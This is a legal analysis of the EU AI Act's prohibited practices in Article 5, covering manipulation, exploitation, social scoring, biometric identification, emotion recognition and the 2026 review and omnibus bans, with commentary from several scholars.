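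In their study, Hacker and colleagues suggest taking credit scoring and insurance off the high-risk list and leaving them to financial regulation, which would make a real difference to loan applicants. They argue that the overlap creates costs without much benefit to consumers, and that lawmakers could add missing safeguards, such as human oversight, to the financial rules.

Much of banking supervision exists to keep banks solvent, so a scoring system can predict defaults well enough to satisfy a supervisor and still treat some groups unfairly. Taking credit scoring off the high-risk list would also remove it from Article 86, so lawmakers would have to write that article's right to an explanation into the financial rules. The Consumer Credit Directive already provides a similar right for consumer loans, but a self-employed person who applies for a business loan is not a consumer and would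 have only the GDPR to rely on.

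## Are the bans clear, and do they cover enough?

Vague wording does more harm in Article 5 than elsewhere in the Act, because a company that breaks one of the bans has to stop the practice and risks the Act's highest fines. The legislators raised these to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. By contrast, a provider that falls short of the duties for high-risk systems can usually fix its system and keep selling it.

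*The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2021 brief from the Stanford research institute HAI, lists the draft's four bans. They covered harmful subliminal techniques, exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as the young or people with disabilities, social scoring, and police use of live biometric identification in public places.

Rostalski and Weiss wrote about these bans in the ZfDR article and in Hilgendorf and Roth-Isigkeit's 2023 handbook, but it is uncertain how much of the handbook's chapter is theirs. The library entry credits them only with the pages up to 41, where the part on police biometrics starts, and the handbook's table of contents names no authors for individual chapters. Another contributor may have written the rest, or the library may have the wrong page range. Rostalski and Weiss may well have written the suggestions at the end of the chapter, but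 this evidence is too weak to attribute the suggestions to them.

### Influence that people do not notice

The draft banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour. The handbook chapter divides this ban into three conditions. A system had to influence people outside their awareness, be intended to change their behaviour substantially, and cause, or be likely to cause, physical or psychological harm.

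The meaning of "beyond a person's consciousness" is unclear. On a narrow reading, it covers only stimuli that people cannot perceive at all, such as a picture shown for a few thousandths of a second. A wider reading also includes stimuli that people perceive without noticing their effect, as happens with much ordinary advertising.

Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, did not clarify this when she presented the ban. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021), her example was a voice-assisted toy that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous. Because the child hears the voice, the example fits the ban on exploiting children's vulnerability better, unless the wide reading is right.

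Rostalski and Weiss discuss the phrase in the ZfDR article (p. 338). Engelhard and Schiemann cite that passage for a detailed interpretation but do not report its conclusion. Rostalski and Weiss evidently thought the phrase needed explaining, but this does not mean they considered it too vague.

In *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, Grady (2022) objected to the ban altogether. He thought it rested on unfounded fears of mind control, was unnecessary given other legal safeguards, and would hold back legitimate uses of AI.

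### An app that makes its user overspend

Suppose a shopping app shows a customer pictures of handbags, too briefly for her to notice, and a learning program picks the moments when she is most likely to buy. Over a month she spends 900 euros more than she had planned. (Whether hidden pictures really sell handbags is another matter.)

Under the 2021 wording, the pictures meet the condition of influencing people outside their awareness, even on the narrow reading. The draft also required the system to use the technique "in order to" distort behaviour. That purpose is clear if the developers built in the pictures to make customers buy things they did not want. It is less clear if they only told the program to maximise sales and it found the technique by itself.

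The ban most likely doesn't apply, because the customer has lost money and the draft covered only physical and psychological harm. She would have to argue that the debts had made her ill or were likely to.

The legislators changed all three conditions. After amendments from Parliament, they added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. It is now enough that a system distorts people's behaviour, even if that isn't its purpose, when it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and they decide differently as a result. The harm must be "significant", but it no longer has to be physical or psychological. Recital 5, which Zankl reprints, counts economic damage among the harms AI can do, and recital 29, on manipulation, mentions financial interests.

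So the app probably breaks the adopted ban, provided that 900 euros is a significant loss. The Act sets no amount, and 900 euros could be a ruinous loss for a trainee but a minor one for a surgeon. If the app instead took five euros a month from each of a million customers, no single customer would suffer significant harm. But the adopted wording also covers harm to groups, so an authority could argue that the customers suffer significant harm as a group.

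The adopted ban also covers tricks that people can see. If the app shows a clock counting down to the end of a sale that never ends, the adopted ban can apply because the clock is deceptive. The draft's ban would hardly have applied, because the customer sees the clock.

It remains unclear whether the manipulation ban requires intent, because the adopted text refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban as applying even when nobody intended to manipulate. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 should help companies with such questions, but Pingen (2025) points out in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that they are not binding. Radel-Cormann (2025) reports in *Prohibited AI practices* that the guidelines link the ban to preventing harmful AI-driven advertisements, so the Commission does at least see advertising as a target.

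The Act requires the European Commission to review the bans every year, and the *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is the first such review. Several organisations and individuals had asked the Commission about addictive design and dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. The Commission replied that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability already cover the worst cases, and that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the Digital Services Act may cover others. It still called these practices a serious concern and promised to monitor them. This reply partly supports Grady's point about other legal safeguards, although the Commission notes that other laws approach such problems differently and are enforced by different means.

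### Exploiting people's weaknesses

The draft banned AI systems that exploited a group's vulnerability due to age or a physical or mental disability. The ban could apply even if the system did not work in secret, but it had the same conditions on purpose and on physical or psychological harm as the ban on subliminal techniques.

The draft ban left out poverty. If the shopping app looked for customers in debt and openly offered them expensive instant credit, the draft would not have protected them as a group or counted their losses as harm. The adopted ban includes people in a specific social or economic situation and covers individuals as well as groups. As with manipulation, a distorting effect is now enough, but the harm must be significant.

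It is still unclear what "social situation" covers. Someone who has just lost a partner may be easy to exploit without being old, disabled or poor. The question matters for chatbots that offer emotional support. One member state asked whether these should be classified as high-risk. In its review, the European Commission said the most harmful ones may already fall under the bans on manipulation and exploitation. Most of the others are not on the high-risk list, so their providers mainly have to tell people they are talking to a machine.

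### Social scoring

Under the draft, public authorities and companies working for them could not use AI to rate people's trustworthiness over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personality, if the score led to certain kinds of disadvantage. The ban covered disadvantages that were unjustified, disproportionate or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. For example, a city could not use such a score to move parents down a nursery waiting list because of their parking fines.

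Engelhard and Schiemann point out that purely private social scoring stayed legal when the ban applied only to public authorities. They cite Rostalski and Weiss (pp. 340 f.) for a detailed discussion of the ban, but not for this criticism. The legislators have since dropped the restriction to public authorities, so a large landlord who rejects tenants because of their behaviour on social media could now break the ban.

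The ban on social scoring still depends on whether a disadvantage is unjustified or disproportionate. Companies will find this test harder to apply than authorities will, since authorities have to justify their decisions anyway. Ordinary credit scoring should pass if it uses relevant financial data, such as a missed loan payment, but this becomes more doubtful as the data becomes less related to a person's finances.

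### Live face recognition by the police

The draft's fourth ban concerned real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. Engelhard and Schiemann, citing Rostalski and Weiss (p. 342) among others, note that the definition of biometric data was wide enough to cover retina scans and patterns of movement as well as faces. "Real-time" included short delays, so the police could not have avoided the ban by briefly delaying the comparison.

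Unlike the other three bans, this one covered only the use of a system, not its sale. It also did not apply to use for private purposes, such as a supermarket looking for known shoplifters. Data protection law and the high-risk rules still governed such use.

Member states could allow the police to use the technology in three situations:

- to search for particular victims of crime or missing children;
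- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in crimes on the list for the European Arrest Warrant that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A court or an administrative authority had to approve each use, except in urgent cases, and the police had to weigh the harm they wanted to prevent against the intrusion into people's rights.

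Engelhard and Schiemann thought so many exceptions made the rule look more like a permission than a ban. They also expected national rules to diverge, which the regulation was supposed to prevent, because each state could choose whether and how to use the exceptions. They asked for fewer and clearer exceptions. They say Dimitrios Linardatos shares their view as a whole, and they cite articles by Bomhard and Merkle and by Ebers, Hoch and others as similar. They describe Rostalski and Weiss as critical too (pp. 343 f.), but don't say which exceptions the two objected to.

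Engelhard and Schiemann also criticised the draft for banning only live identification. The police could still legally record a demonstration and search the recording for faces the next day, using what the draft classed as a high-risk system. The Commission did not explain why it treated the two cases differently. Rostalski and Weiss, quoting two other lawyers, saw the purpose of the ban as protection from an Orwellian state in which people have no secrets. By that standard, a search the next day can be just as bad, because people may stay away from a demonstration if they expect the police to identify them afterwards. Live identification has the additional danger that the police can stop someone on the spot because of a false match.

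The legislators narrowed the exceptions without removing them. The adopted Act has its own list of crimes, which includes murder, rape and terrorism. Simple fraud, which was on the arrest warrant list, is not included. The crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for, and they must first assess the effects on fundamental rights. States decide whether to allow any of these uses, so the rules can still differ from country to country.

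The adopted Act requires a court or an administrative authority to approve searches of recordings, within 48 hours at the latest, and rules out untargeted searches. But these conditions belong to the high-risk duties, so they do not apply until December 2027.

### Reading emotions and sorting people by their bodies

The adopted ban on emotion recognition partly delivers the rethink that Rostalski and Weiss wanted. A school may not use cameras to detect which pupils look bored, and an employer may not monitor call-centre employees' moods through their voices. Medical and safety uses are exempt. Shops may still analyse customers' faces for emotions, and border authorities may do the same with asylum seekers, if they meet the duties for high-risk systems once these apply.

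In the consultation for the 2026 review, many participants asked for a wider ban, and several specifically mentioned migration. The European Commission saw no immediate need for one, because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect fundamental rights. That argument is weak because the rules did not yet apply in May 2026, so nobody could have had such evidence. The Commission did list the question for further examination.

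Biometric categorisation uses people's bodily features to sort them into groups, for instance by age or ethnic origin. The draft's definition also mentioned sexual and political orientation, which Engelhard and Schiemann found incomprehensible. They criticised the lack of a general ban on recognising such sensitive traits, which they considered irrelevant to police work. They cite the *Gender Shades* study by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) on the risk of discrimination. It found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women and, in some cases, no more than 0.3 per cent for white men. The study tested how well programs distinguished women from men, so its results are more relevant to categorisation than to identifying individuals.

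The adopted Act bans the use of biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover a filter that shows customers how glasses would look on them, because recital 16, reprinted in Zankl, excludes features inseparable from another commercial service. More importantly, the ban has an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Engelhard and Schiemann had police use in mind, so the legislators only partly met their criticism.

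### AI in the courts

In her 2021 expert paper, Rostalski distinguishes software that supports lawyers and judges from software that replaces them. Supporting software includes online information for people with a legal problem and programs that organise files. She notes that many people welcome it because it saves time and can make legal advice cheaper.

She sees a danger where such software influences the decision itself. Some programs predict how a court will rule, and a judge who uses one may feel less free to depart from the prediction and lose sight of the individual case. She also cites COMPAS, an American program that helps judges decide on probation, as an example of the problems bias can cause.

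Rostalski worries most about software that replaces judges, though this may not be possible because legal language is hard to formalise. Law restricts people's freedom, and in her view the legal system rests on exchanging reasons for these restrictions. A black box cannot supply reasons, so on this argument it does not meet the requirements for applying the law, even if its results match those of good judges.

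The argument works well against a program that outputs only the length of a prison sentence. It is harder to apply to a language model, which can write pages of reasons for any outcome. Whether it applies there depends on whether the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the result. Rostalski's notion of explainability suggests that they must, because it concerns the factors behind the particular decision. One could object that human judges also sometimes decide first and find their reasons later, but a judge has to listen to the parties and may change her mind. Rostalski speaks of an exchange of reasons, which requires more than a written justification.

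Rostalski does not say in the paper that Article 5 should ban such systems, and the legislators did not ban them. Software that helps judges to research facts and law, or to apply the law to a case, was high-risk in the draft and remains so. Recital 61 adds that a human must make the final decision, which is close to Rostalski's position, but the recital is not binding. The right to a fair trial and the GDPR, rather than Article 5, would be the first obstacles for a state that wanted software to decide small claims.

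The adopted Act comes closest to a ban in this field by forbidding assessments of the risk that someone will commit an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. COMPAS would probably escape this ban because it also uses a person's criminal record. The legislators added another ban that was not in the draft, on building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras.

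### The 2026 review and the newest bans

In its review, the Commission asked whether each proposed ban addressed a new practice that undermines EU values or fundamental rights and is missing from Article 5, and whether other EU law left a gap. Most member states saw no need for changes, mainly because they had little experience with the bans. National authorities could not enforce the bans until August 2026, and some states had not named an authority when the Commission wrote its report.

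The Commission also received 547 answers to a public consultation in the summer of 2025. Slightly more than 10 per cent of the participants suggested further bans. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list, so the low figure does not show broad satisfaction with Article 5.

The Commission missed its August 2025 deadline for the review, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. It told a member of the European Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. By then, Parliament and the Council were working on such a ban as part of the digital omnibus. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

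Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains when the two new bans, on intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, apply. The first also covers video and audio, but only if the result is realistic and the person identifiable. A provider breaks the bans if its system is meant to produce such material, or if anyone can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to produce it and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for that specific purpose.

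A company that sells an image generator to advertising agencies breaks the ban if the program will undress anyone in an uploaded photograph and the company has installed no safeguards, but an agency that uses the program to design posters does not. The legislators describe the forbidden result much more exactly here than in the ban on manipulation, but providers and authorities will still argue about which safety measures are reasonable.

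EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the new bans are meant to address real harms but says that legislators rushed them and should have used the review procedure. That procedure would have allowed consultation on the wording and perhaps improved it. But only new legislation can change Article 5, so the review could not have created a ban by itself, and victims would have had to wait longer for one. EDRi also points out that the omnibus did not close an older gap, which lets companies export AI systems that Article 5 prohibits within the EU.
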